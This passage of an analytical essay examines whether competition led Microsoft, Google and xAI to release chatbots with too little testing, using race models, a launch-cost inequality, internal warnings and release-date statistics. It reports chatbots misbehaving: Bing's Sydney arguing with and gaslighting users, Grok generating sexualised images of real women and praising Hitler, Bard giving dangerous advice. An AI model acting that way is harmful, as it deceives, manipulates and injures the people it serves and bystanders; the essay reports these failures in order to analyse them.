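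Both explanations can be true of the same launch. A deadline probably does more damage in a company where complaints already get lost than in one with a strong review board. Competition can also shape a company's character over time. Allan Dafoe, director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that technology only opens a door, and that military and economic competition forces people through it. Groups that refuse a useful technology eventually have to adopt it or lose resources to groups that use it. Amodei has similarly said that if Anthropic sat on the sidelines, "we're just going to lose and stop existing as a company".

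People who blame competition would expect the company to become more careful if its rivals disappeared, while those who blame the company's character would expect much the same failures. The second group would rather change the company's leadership or review process than ask all companies to slow down together.

### Can competition reward safety?

Anthropic lists "ignite a race to the top on safety" among its values and hopes to make AI developers compete on safety. According to its *Making AI systems you can rely on*, building reliable and secure systems is a shared responsibility, "and the market agrees". If customers prefer the safer product, a developer that cuts its testing will lose business, and its rivals will have a reason to test more.

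Anthropic's growth gives some support to the view that safety can help a company compete. Kahn reported in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* that the company's emphasis on safety was helping it win large business customers when it was worth $183 billion. By February 2026 investors valued it at $380 billion, and its revenue was running at $14 billion a year. According to Fortune (2026), its safety-first reputation has reassured corporate buyers that its models are less risky than competitors', although Amodei's constant talk of danger may feed distrust of AI. The figures don't show how many customers chose Claude because it was safer and how many because it was better at their work.

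Amodei, however, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work, which he thinks is more extensive than other companies', made things harder. If that work brought in enough business to cover its cost, it wouldn't add to the pressure. Perhaps it covers only part of the cost, or takes time to cover it.

According to Dafoe, competition encourages safety when safety is a critical part of winning. Much of what people mean by safety is also part of performance. A business that wants accurate answers will reject a chatbot that invents them, so the chatbot's maker has to fix the fault to compete. Dafoe therefore suggests reserving the word "safety" for whatever remains after a company has done everything that helps it win. Competition will tend to reduce that remainder, because the company could have spent the same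 money or time on winning.

Microsoft had a commercial reason to fix Sydney, because people who want help from a search engine don't want it to insult them. But many of the people who used Grok to undress women in photographs got what they asked for. The women who were harmed weren't the customers for that feature, and they couldn't have protected themselves by switching to another chatbot. In a case like that, regulators, courts, advertisers or the wider public have to punish the company.

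Critics of Dafoe's position have argued that competition makes AI less safe entirely because AI can harm outsiders. If it endangered only its makers and customers, they think, competition wouldn't reduce safety much. Parents, for example, pay extra for safe baby products, and makers compete to provide them. Dafoe replied that people in a contest can accept too much risk even when they alone would suffer, just as bidders can spend too much in an auction where even the losers pay. Harm to outsiders makes this problem worse.

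He also pointed out that pressure depends on how much a little extra effort improves a company's chance of winning. A company that is far ahead or hopelessly behind gains little from hurrying, so the pressure is greatest when competitors are level. A company that is behind is therefore likely to cut its testing mainly when it thinks it can still catch up, as Microsoft, Google and xAI all seem to have thought.

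The effect of competition on testing also depends on what the companies are competing on. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* distinguishes competition over performance, cost, and the date when a system is ready. Most contests involve all three to some degree. An extra month of testing can improve a company's position if users choose the chatbot that works best, but the company may lose the market if users choose the first one and stay with it.

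### A race in which others may find out

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) turned these ideas into a game in *To regulate or not*. Two developers each need to complete *W* rounds of work, and the first to finish wins a large prize, *B*. In every round they also share a smaller benefit, *b*, from the products they already sell. A developer that takes precautions works at speed 1, and the precautions reduce its payoff by *c* in each round. One that ignores them avoids this reduction and works at a higher speed, *s*, which also gives it a larger share of *b*.

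A developer that plays Unsafe throughout has a probability *r* of a setback in which it loses everything it has earned. In each round, others may also find out, with probability *f*, and the developer then earns nothing in that round. If its competitor played Safe, the competitor gets that round's whole market. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), which uses a later version of the model, explains that customers don't adopt a product once they learn that its maker disregarded safety.

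The table shows what a developer earns in one round, before any prize or setback, if *b* is 4, *c* is 1 and *s* is 1.5. Han and colleagues use these values in their examples.

| Developer's choice | Competitor's choice | No chance of exposure | 50 percent chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 | 1.5 |

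With no chance of exposure, Unsafe earns more whatever the competitor does. Fernández Domingos and Han used those payoffs in their experiment with online volunteers. With a 50 percent chance, a developer earns more by playing Safe if its competitor plays Unsafe, but still earns slightly more by playing Unsafe if its competitor plays Safe. Playing Unsafe against a Safe competitor earns 2.4 × (1 − *f*), where *f* is the chance of exposure. When *f* is greater than about 58 percent, this falls below the 1 that the developer would earn by playing Safe, so Safe earns more whatever the competitor does.

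This changes if the prize is large and near. Suppose *B* is 10,000 and the race takes 100 rounds at normal speed. An Unsafe developer facing a Safe one finishes in about 67 rounds and takes the whole prize, which is worth 150 for each round it worked. A 50 percent chance of exposure lowers its other earnings by 1.2 per round, which is too little to matter, so only the risk of a setback can deter it.

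In a short race like this, we can ignore *b* and *c* and compare the shares of the prize. Two Safe developers each earn an average of *B*/2*W* per round. Two Unsafe developers each earn *sB*/2*W*, multiplied by 1 − *r* to allow for setbacks. Both are better off playing Safe if *r* exceeds 1 − 1/*s*, which is 33 percent when *s* is 1.5.

That doesn't mean they will. Han and colleagues simulated 100 developers that tend to copy whoever is earning more. Safe behaviour tends to spread only if *r* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*), or about 78 percent. The 3 comes from adding up each kind of developer's earnings against both kinds of competitor. An Unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a Safe one, while two developers of the same kind split it. Unsafe developers also get their winnings faster. When *r* is between 33 and 78 percent, copying each other leaves all the developers worse off. This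 range grows with more than two teams, because it is more likely that at least one is Unsafe and wins.

Below 33 percent, Han and colleagues consider Unsafe development the better outcome, because the gain in speed outweighs the setbacks. But they count only the developers' earnings, so a chatbot that harms its users or strangers could be a success by this measure.

Exposure matters much more in a very long race. Over a million rounds, the same prize of 10,000 adds only 0.015 to an Unsafe winner's earnings per round, so developers care about their current products. Unsafe behaviour becomes rare if either exposure or a setback is likely enough. Han and colleagues also considered a harsher penalty, in which a developer caught by others also loses its benefits in later rounds. This makes no difference in a short race, but in a long one it works as well as certain detection. But close monitoring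 can also discourage risks that are worth taking when setbacks are unlikely.

Cimpeanu and colleagues found in simulations that unsafe behaviour was much less common when a few developers had many competitors and most had few. Giving every developer the same small number of competitors had almost no effect. The researchers suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry by focusing on a minority of its developers.

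The chatbot market looks more like the long race, since Microsoft's head start in conversational search didn't win it the market. The game therefore gives some support to the view that customers can discipline careless companies. But in the game, a developer whose carelessness is exposed always loses that round's earnings. With chatbots, the public can learn about a failure and keep using the product, so publicity alone doesn't guarantee a penalty.

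### The deterrence condition

For a company choosing a launch date, all this comes down to a comparison of costs and gains. Let *G* be the company's gain from launching early, and *C* the cost to the company of a public failure. Let *p*₁ be the probability of failure if it launches early, and *p*₂ the probability if it tests for longer. Launching early pays when

*G* > (*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *C*.

The deterrence condition holds when the right-hand side is greater. Only the added probability of failure counts, because waiting doesn't save a company the whole cost of a failure if the product might fail anyway.

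In an invented example, a company can launch a chatbot in February or keep testing it until May. The chance of a public failure is 30 percent if it launches in February and 10 percent if it launches in May. A failure would cost $2 billion in lost customers, repairs and fines, so launching early adds 0.2 × $2 billion = $400 million to the expected cost. If the three extra months on the market are worth $250 million, the company should wait.

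Each explanation of the launches changes a different part of this calculation:

- **Competition** raises *G*. If a rival is about to launch and being first is now worth $500 million, the company should go in February.
- If **most faults appear only in use**, the extra testing achieves less. Suppose it reduces the chance of failure from 30 percent to only 25. The expected saving from waiting falls to $100 million, and the company should launch in February even without a rival. Anything useful it learns from the public adds to *G* as well.
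- **A company's character** affects whether it makes the calculation properly. If complaints never reach the executives, they may think that the chance of failure in February is 12 percent, only two points higher than in May. An owner who likes to provoke people may not count a scandal as a cost.
- **Punishment** determines *C*. If users and bystanders bear half of the $2 billion, the company's expected extra cost is only $200 million, and it gains by launching early. Waiting would still be better for everyone taken together.

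Several of these explanations can be true at once. Microsoft could have faced a higher *G* because of Google, expected little from more laboratory testing, and relied on a small preview to keep *C* low. It is harder to reconcile the claim that competition rewards safety with the claim that it made a particular company rush, because the penalty for the same launch can't be both large enough to make waiting profitable and too small to do so. If the penalty was large enough and the company launched early anyway, its executives most likely misjudged the risk or didn't care about it.

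## What the companies were told before launch

To tell whether an executive misjudged a risk or understood it and didn't care, we need to know what other people had told the company before launch. Staff, partners or users warned Microsoft, Google and Musk's companies about at least one product each. Some of the warnings closely described the fault that appeared later and others hardly described it at all. Outsiders can also check some of the warnings much better than others.

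The best evidence is a published complaint, or an admission that embarrasses the company making it. Witnesses in court face a penalty for lying, although the side that calls them chooses most of the questions. A document that reporters have seen shows what somebody wrote at the time, but readers usually get only an extract. Anonymous accounts are weaker because readers can't judge what the speaker could have known, though they are more convincing when several people tell the same story.

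### Bing: ethicists, testers and OpenAI

Around May 2022, nine months before the new Bing launched, ethicists and other employees at Microsoft warned in several documents that the technology behind a planned chatbot could fill Facebook groups with disinformation, weaken people's critical thinking and damage the factual basis of society. The New York Times reported this in April 2023, drawing on internal documents and 15 current and former employees of Microsoft and Google. Communications Today reprinted the article as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*.

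In the summer of 2022, Nadella decided the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it. Three people involved in the work said that ethics experts on the chatbot couldn't find out what data OpenAI had used to build its systems, although transparency was one of Microsoft's principles. Some staff also argued that a search engine was a particularly bad place for a chatbot that sometimes gave untrue answers, according to one person who knew of the conversations. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, replied that experts from across the company had worked on Bing and that key people had access to the training data. She added that linking the chatbot to search results had made it more accurate. Both accounts of data access could be true if the ethics experts weren't among those key people.

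The ethicists feared gradual damage to public debate. None of these objections covered behavior like Sydney's, such as telling a columnist to leave his marriage. The ethics team came closer only after the launch, when it recorded a concern that people might mistake a chatbot that says "I" and uses emojis for a human.

The complaints from India were far more precise. A user posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022 that Sydney became rude after a comparison with a robot called Sofia. When the user mentioned reporting it, the chatbot answered that nobody would listen, according to Mollman. The software developer Willison (2023) noted in *Items tagged bing* that the thread showed all the misbehaviour that had come to light in the few weeks before he wrote, including arguing and gaslighting. Semafor reported that another tester told Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely.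 A customer service representative, apparently baffled, asked whether one of the posts was about Bing.

These complaints were public, but it isn't clear that anyone responsible for Bing read them. In February 2023 Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, wrote on Twitter that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". According to Semafor, he later conceded that the team seemed to have overlooked some complaints. If so, Microsoft failed to notice the complaints rather than deciding to launch despite them.

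OpenAI's warning is the one Microsoft is most likely to have heard. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had cautioned Microsoft early that year against rushing GPT-4 into Bing without further training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. OpenAI mentioned "inaccurate or bizarre" responses, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*. The advice concerned the model that people went on to use. Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that the Bing preview had run on an early version of GPT-4 from the start, GeekWire reported.

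Microsoft launched on 7 February, so a warning given in the new year came at most about five weeks earlier. Further training would almost certainly have delayed the launch. In TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*, Microsoft's only reply was that it doesn't comment on rumours or speculation.

This warning came from people who knew the model, and it roughly described what later went wrong, but it is hard to check. Neither Engadget nor TheWrap reports who at OpenAI gave the advice, who at Microsoft received it, or whether anybody wrote it down. The two companies were partners, but their sales teams sometimes pitched to the same customers, so people at OpenAI had some reason to favour a story that made Microsoft look careless. Microsoft employees had reportedly been surprised at how quickly OpenAI itself launched ChatGPT.

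### The release in India without a safety review

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models for major risks before the public could use them. Its review could have produced a timely warning, but in June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Roose (2024) that Microsoft had gone ahead without it.

Kokotajlo said that in 2022 Microsoft quietly began testing a version of Bing in India, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. Colleagues told him that the safety board hadn't approved the test. He said the board learned of it from a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

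Kokotajlo was passing on what others had told him, and he had left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly. But he gave his name, and he had risked shares worth about $1.7 million by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

Microsoft at first denied the story. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, said the tests in India hadn't used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and his denial appears in the early version of the article in the NZ Herald. Platformer's sceptical *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* also cited the denial and pointed out that the India tests were Kokotajlo's only specific complaint. Shaw later said that, after more research, Microsoft had found that Bing did run "a small flight", or limited trial, that mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. He added that the safety board hadn't reviewed the tests beforehand,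 although they received approval later.

Microsoft's admission is stronger evidence than Kokotajlo's account because it went against the company's own interest. It shows that Microsoft skipped the review, but not how the board reacted to the reports of strange behaviour. The later approval could mean that the board investigated the reports and was satisfied, or that it didn't pursue them. Shaw had also said that a predecessor of the board reviewed and approved the first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023, so the public launch of Bing went through some review.

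The correction also changes how we should read the forum complaints. In February 2023 Microsoft said the feature it had tested in India was based on "earlier models". Sixteen months later it turned out that some users there had received answers from an early version of GPT-4. The person who complained in November 2022 may therefore have been using either an older model or a version of the one that unsettled Roose the following February. If it was GPT-4, a member of the public had already tested the model and reported its main fault.

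OpenAI's directors, who are separate from the joint safety board, also heard about the episode late. *The New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that an employee took one of them, Tasha McCauley, aside as she left a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Zvi's commentary on the article, *OpenAI #16*, quotes Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, as saying that the matter was "completely ignored". *The New Yorker* calls the model an early version of ChatGPT, but Microsoft more accurately describes it as an early GPT-4.

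A month later, OpenAI's attitude to safety came up in sworn testimony in Musk's lawsuit, which accused Altman and the company of abandoning their charitable mission. In a recorded deposition, McCauley said the board had come to doubt what Altman told it. Musk's lawyers also called Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI and left after learning at the end of 2024 that it would dissolve her team. She said the company had become less interested in research and more interested in products, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

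Musk owns a competitor, xAI, and his lawyers naturally picked witnesses who would damage Altman. But Campbell also said that xAI probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*. Helen Toner, another former director, testified that when the board fired Altman, its main worry was his leadership and his relationships with investors, not the safety of ChatGPT.

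Skipping a review is also different from ignoring a warning, because nobody knows what the reviewers would have found. They might have approved the Indian trial without comment, as reviewers often do with small tests. But the public first complained about Sydney's behaviour during that trial, and a board following it from the start would have had reason to ask how users were getting on.

### Bard: the staff message and the edited review

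Google's researchers warned about large language models long before Bard. In 2020 the company stopped Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI research, from publishing a paper on the abusive or discriminatory language that such models could produce. In January 2022 it refused to let another researcher, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, publish a paper arguing that the biggest models are more vulnerable to attack and endanger privacy. Gennai's responsible innovation group also had concerns about chatbots, including false information, harm to users who become emotionally attached to them, and mass harassment online.

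The objections to Bard itself date from February and March 2023. In February an employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Bloomberg reported that nearly 7,000 people viewed the message and that many of them agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong. Bloomberg doesn't say how many agreed, though all 7,000 are sometimes treated as objectors.

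Shortly before Bard's public release, one employee who had tried it at Google's request called it "a pathological liar". Another said it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third thought its answers about scuba diving could kill someone. Bloomberg took these remarks from screenshots, so we can be fairly sure employees wrote them, but we can't tell how typical they were of everyone who tested Bard.

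In March, two members of Gennai's group submitted their evaluation of Bard's risks and recommended that Google block the release. Two people familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai took out the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Gennai said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers weren't supposed to give an opinion on whether to proceed, and that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms".

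She told Bloomberg that the decision wasn't hers alone. After adding to the reviewers' list of risks, she passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders in product, research and business. They decided that a limited, experimental launch was appropriate, with continued training, stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Google said it released Bard as a limited experiment because of these internal debates.

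The two accounts differ on whether Gennai made the risks look smaller, and only comparing the two versions of the document could settle that. They differ much less on whether she removed the recommendation to stop the launch. Gennai explained why she thought it didn't belong in the evaluation, and neither newspaper quotes her denying that she removed it. The senior leaders may therefore have approved the launch without reading that two of the company's reviewers wanted to stop it.

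To users, the label "experiment" was a request for patience, but if Gennai is right about Google's procedure, it also meant that the people who assessed the risks had no say in whether to launch. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary anyway, except in sensitive areas such as biometrics and children.

Some Google employees thought the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Bloomberg quotes no document that supports this view, but people who are satisfied with a product seldom write memos about it, so the written record tends to make a company look more worried than it was.

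These warnings are good evidence of what Google knew when it opened Bard to the public, but little or no evidence that anyone predicted Bard's best-known failure, the telescope error in the February advertisement. The two reviewers wrote their evaluation in March, after newspapers had covered the error. Bloomberg dates the staff message only to February, so its author may have known about the error too.

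### Gemini: one anonymous source

The evidence of a warning about Gemini's pictures of people is very weak. It comes from an anonymous former employee, whom Fox Business' *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'* describes as high-level. According to this person, the experts who reviewed the model called it unsafe, but Gennai changed their responses and sent the product on to the leadership. The former employee also said that when employees asked to examine Bard's data because some early results looked concerning, they were told that Google had to get to market because it was losing to ChatGPT. Google replied that these were old claims from a single former employee and misrepresented how it launches AI products.

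Most of the article is about Bard in early 2023, despite its headline. The review it describes appears to be the one the Times and Bloomberg had already reported, and the image generator came out almost a year after that review. A warning that the first version of Bard was unsafe doesn't show whether anyone warned Google about the pictures.

The former employee also said that Google had stopped caring about fairness and bias. But according to Raghavan, the feature went wrong because Google had tuned it to show a range of people and failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. A team that had given up on bias wouldn't have done that tuning.

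The source did make one claim that fits better, which is that Google did not require its generative AI or image teams to work with the fairness specialists, who reported to different managers. Reviewers could ask a product team to run tests, the source said, but the team could refuse. Fairness specialists might well have thought to test historical subjects, so a company organised this way could have missed the fault without anyone having warned it. But the claim is about Google in general and comes from one person.

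### Grok: warnings about sexual images

The warnings about Grok's image editing described the later failure better than any others from inside a company. Safety teams at X repeatedly told management, in meetings and messages, that the company's AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities, and that the images might be illegal. Siddiqui and colleagues heard this from two of the more than half a dozen former X and xAI employees they interviewed, some of whom spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation. The reporters also obtained documents, but the ones they describe in detail concern other matters, such as a waiver in which xAI staff agreed to work with sexual content.

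The X staff had reason to worry about images altered by Grok. X usually caught child abuse images by comparing uploads with a database of known illegal ones, and a newly altered image wouldn't automatically match any of them.

Siddiqui and colleagues don't date the warnings, but other evidence shows that the problem was visible well before xAI built the editing tools into X in December 2025. In June 2025, an X post that received more than 27 million views complained that Grok was responding to requests to undress or edit photographs of real women. Someone who worked with Grok's image generator said that such requests had been common since the spring and estimated that Grok complied about 90 percent of the time. The company could therefore have known about the problem by June, whether or not the account from X's safety teams is reliable.

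The same people said xAI had few staff to receive a warning. For most of 2025, its AI safety team had two or three people, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. Members of X's safety teams had trouble working out which part of xAI to contact. In early December, three of the senior employees who oversaw product safety, AI safety and the model's behaviour announced that they were leaving.

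Critics often cite the size of xAI's safety team, two or three people, but a larger team of the same kind might not have looked at image editing. The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons with Grok, and a small group of senior leaders was mainly responsible for other widespread harms. The team's size shows how much xAI was prepared to spend on safety compared with its rivals. It also fits the view that the company's character mattered more than the market, since OpenAI faced the same competition with a much bigger team.

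Neither X nor xAI responded to the reporters' detailed questions. Musk said publicly that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, and that the company would immediately fix the bug if hostile prompts made it do something unexpected. Grok complied with an estimated 90 percent of requests to undress people, so it's difficult to call that behaviour unexpected. But the estimate covers all such requests, and making these pictures of adults wasn't illegal everywhere. X later promised to block them only where they were illegal. Management may have understood the warnings but disagreed that most of the images were a fault.

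The reporters mention no comparable warning in their account of July 2025, when Grok praised Hitler. Their sources talked about sexual content and the size of the safety team.

### How much an objection proves

Large companies pay people to object to products that aren't ready. Nyalleng Moorosi, a former Google researcher, told Bloomberg that in ethical AI work "you were literally hired to say, I don't think this is population-ready". If reviewers do their job, most important launches will have a critical memo. Reporters look for these memos mostly after a launch fails, so the published cases make warnings look more accurate than they are.

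In a made-up example, 20 out of 100 launches failed in public. Somebody had objected beforehand to 16 of those 20, and to 48 of the 80 launches that went well. Of the 64 launches with an objection, 25 percent failed. A manager who learns of an objection should therefore raise the estimated chance of failure from 20 percent to 25, and might reasonably go ahead.

Precise warnings are stronger evidence that a launch will fail because they are rarer. Suppose somebody described the eventual fault before 8 of the 20 failures, and somebody gave an equally precise warning that proved wrong before 4 of the 80 successes. Then 8 of the 12 launches with a precise warning failed, or two-thirds. A manager who receives a warning like that and launches without checking it is taking a much bigger risk.

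We can't replace these numbers with real ones, because nobody has collected the objections to launches that went well. A few cases avoid the bias. In 2020 Google announced Meena, a chatbot similar to Bard, but then kept it from the public because it considered it too risky, according to three people who spoke to the Times. Cautious staff could win an argument at Google before it had to compete with ChatGPT. In March 2023, Google opened Bard to the public after some of the angriest objections on record, and that launch isn't remembered as a disaster.

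Another case became public through a lawsuit, in which Musk's lawyers contend that Altman released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and falsely told colleagues that it didn't need one. McCauley also accused him under oath of misleading people about the review. No scandal like Sydney followed that release. David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side paid as an expert witness, said that a board couldn't accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. That's a sound principle for a board, but since a model can turn out to be safe without a review, a skipped review is poor evidence about what caused a particular failure.

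### Did the warnings name the fault?

| Warning | Evidence | What people warned about | Match with the public failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing: ethicists, about May 2022 | Internal documents and staff accounts | Disinformation, weaker critical thinking | None |
| Bing: users in India, November 2022 | Public forum posts | Rude and belligerent replies | Close |
| Bing: OpenAI, early 2023 | Press accounts of a *Wall Street Journal* report | "Inaccurate or bizarre" responses | Fair, but in general terms |
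| Bard: staff message, February 2023 | Message quoted by Bloomberg | Wrong answers to simple questions | Same kind of error, but perhaps written after the advertisement |
| Bard: two reviewers, March 2023 | Two anonymous people; Gennai confirms an edit | Inaccurate and dangerous statements | Written after the advertisement |
| Gemini images | One anonymous person, mostly about Bard | An unsafe model | None |
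| Grok images: X safety teams, undated | Two people | Sexual images of children and celebrities | Close |

The general warnings added little to what the companies already admitted. When Google opened Bard to the public, its announcement included an example of the chatbot getting a fact wrong. An employee who told the leadership that Bard made mistakes was therefore repeating what Google would soon acknowledge publicly. The dispute was over how many mistakes were too many for a product labelled as an experiment, and a count of errors would have helped settle it more than another general warning.

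The precise warnings often failed to reach anyone who could act on them. The Indian complaints seem to have got no further than customer service. X's safety staff reached their own managers but struggled to find the right people at xAI, which made the tool. The Bard reviewers' recommendation was no longer in the document when senior leaders made their decision. A company without rivals can also mishandle warnings this way, but a deadline makes it more dangerous.

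A launch supports the race explanation more directly if someone who could have delayed it received a good warning and went ahead because of a competitor. Two cases nearly meet this standard. Unnamed sources say that OpenAI told Microsoft about bizarre replies shortly before the Bing launch, and that X's safety teams told their managers about sexual images. None of these sources has explained why the managers decided as they did.

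## Did rivals set the dates and shorten the tests?

There is better evidence about whether rivals moved launch dates than about whether companies then tested less, because companies announce their launches and reporters often hear about changes of plan.

### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google built chatbots for years before it had a serious competitor, which lets us compare its behaviour with and without one. It announced Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release. In August 2022 it let people try a limited version of a later model, LaMDA, through its AI Test Kitchen app. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), a reprint from The Washington Post, describes employees who had sent memos for years about adding chat to search, and others who complained that new systems never became products because Google feared bad publicity. Caution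 also suited Google's business because a chatbot that gives a single answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links, and could make Google liable if the answer did harm.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks Google's management declared a "code red". 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned* reports that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, moved staff from several groups onto AI prototypes and products in the months before a conference planned for May. Quartz reports that Google gave its team 100 days to build a competitor. Hsiao, who ran the work, said that the company was asking for "quality over speed, but fast". If the 100 days began in the first half of December, they ended between 11 and 25 March, and Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March. Because Google set the deadline in response to ChatGPT, it is very good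 evidence that a rival affected the launch date.

Google also proposed a "Green Lane" to shorten its assessment of potential harms, The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote, citing The New York Times. In a presentation the Times had seen, Google planned to let product teams carry out some of their own reviews and to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of research and safety executives, to fast-track AI projects. In a recording described in Communications Today, Gennai recalled him saying this was the company's priority, asking for the executives' concerns and adding, "Let's get in line." Some of them replied that they would maintain safety standards.

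Gennai's remark about scores, which Bloomberg dates to the same December, shows where Google was willing to compromise. A score of 80 or 85 percent might be enough for fairness, but child safety still required 100. A company that no longer cared about harm would have had no reason to treat the two differently. Google seems to have decided which risks were worth taking to save time, as a careful company under pressure does in the race models.

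This comparison is stronger evidence than the four failures put together. Every company in those cases had a rival it wanted to catch or pass, so we can't learn from them how often companies fail without one. The Google comparison includes a period when the company had no such rival, and much else about it stayed the same, including its chief executive, its published AI principles and the group that upheld them. We also know about the new policy independently of how Bard turned out, whereas the four launches attracted attention because they went wrong.

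Other things changed at about the same time, however. Technology shares were falling, and in January 2023 Google and its parent company cut about 12,000 jobs. The responsible AI team lost at least three people, including its head of governance and programs, so Google had fewer reviewers partly because it was saving money. Several leading researchers had left Google to start their own companies. Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer, said Google had planned to release LaMDA fully at the end of 2022. If he was right, Google might have launched a chatbot in early 2023 even if OpenAI had never released one.

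Google also learned from ChatGPT that people would enjoy a chatbot and put up with its mistakes. Google's leaders concluded that the public might forgive their company's mistakes too if it called its products "experiments". A company could draw that conclusion without any fear of losing customers. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models a related effect between two firms with similar technology. When laboratory tests are imprecise, a firm may prefer to wait and see how its rival's product fares. Competition can therefore delay a launch until someone else has gone first. Google's long caution and sudden hurry fit this pattern as well as they fit a simple race.

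Meta's behaviour makes it less likely that the change came from something peculiar to Google. Meta released the chatbot Blenderbot three months before ChatGPT, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said it was boring "because it was made safe". In November 2022 Meta withdrew another system, Galactica, after three days of criticism. After ChatGPT's success, Meta employees circulated memos urging the company to approve AI products faster. The fall in technology shares affected both companies and may have influenced both. But it wouldn't by itself lead a company to speed up its ethics reviews, and when Google declared its code red, it named a competitor's product as the emergency.

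This is convincing evidence that ChatGPT changed Google's launch date and its attitude to risk, but the evidence that Google actually tested Bard less is weaker. The Green Lane was a plan to shorten reviews, and Gennai was describing scores that might be acceptable. Nobody has published how long Google spent reviewing Bard or Meena.

### Counting the days between launches

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft presented the new Bing the next day. Microsoft confirmed its event only minutes after Google's announcement but had sent invitations the week before, according to 9to5Google's *Following Google’s Bard reveal, Microsoft confirms February 7 event*. Google may therefore have known about the event beforehand. Windows Report's *Microsoft’s year of AI continues with tentative March announcements* cites a report in The Verge, whose sources said that Microsoft first planned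 to launch in late February and brought the date forward as Google prepared its own announcement.

If those sources were right, Microsoft gave up roughly two or three weeks. This is the most direct evidence in the four cases that a company changed an existing date because of a rival, though it comes secondhand from anonymous sources. It doesn't show how Microsoft would have used the time. Engineers might have tested long conversations or prepared the servers for more users.

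When Google announced Bard on 6 February, it gave access only to selected testers, and the public got access 43 days later. Microsoft's event may have hurried the announcement without shortening those tests. If haste contributed to the telescope error, Google probably rushed the advertisement.

Release dates are less useful evidence in the case of Gemini's pictures of people. That feature came out at the start of February 2024. PromptWire's *AI Model Release Timeline* dates both Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's video generator, Sora, to 15 February, but that was two weeks later, and neither product was the one that failed.

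xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, 22 days after Google released the finished version of Gemini 2.5 Pro (17 June) and 29 days before OpenAI released GPT-5 (7 August). Neither gap was short by 2025 standards. In any case, Grok's antisemitic posts appeared before Grok 4's release.

To know whether a short gap between releases means anything, we need to know how often one would occur by chance. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked models sold between 2024 and 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to them. A model in the top tenth for capability arrived about 11 times a year, and one in the top quarter about 28 times. If models arrive at random at these rates, the chance that none arrives in *D* days is e raised to the power −*rD*/365, where *r* is the number of releases per year. For a gap of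 one day or less, *D* is 3, because the other release can fall on the day before, the same day or the day after.

| Gap between a launch and the nearest other release | Chance at 11 releases a year | Chance at 28 releases a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day or less | 9% | 21% |
| 7 days or less | 36% | 68% |
| 22 days or less | 74% | 97% |

The real chances of a rival's release falling that close are slightly lower, because the rates include the company's own releases. Grok 4's gap of 22 days is still what we would expect from companies that paid no attention to each other. Large companies announced chatbots much less often in early 2023, when Bard and Bing were announced a day apart. At six announcements a year, the chance of two falling within a day of each other is only about 5 percent. Together with the reported change of plan, that makes coincidence a poor explanation for the timing of Bard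 and Bing.

Zhang and colleagues' data offer weak evidence that companies time their releases in response to one another. Of 30 models that ranked in the top tenth at release, eight came from Anthropic, the market leader in most weeks. Four of those came out within about a week of a rival's top model. The other companies released 22 such models in roughly 116 weeks, or one every 5.3 weeks, so if Anthropic had chosen its dates at random, the typical delay after a rival's release would have been three to four weeks. Eight releases are too few to rule out chance, but the difference is in the direction we would expect if companies were racing.

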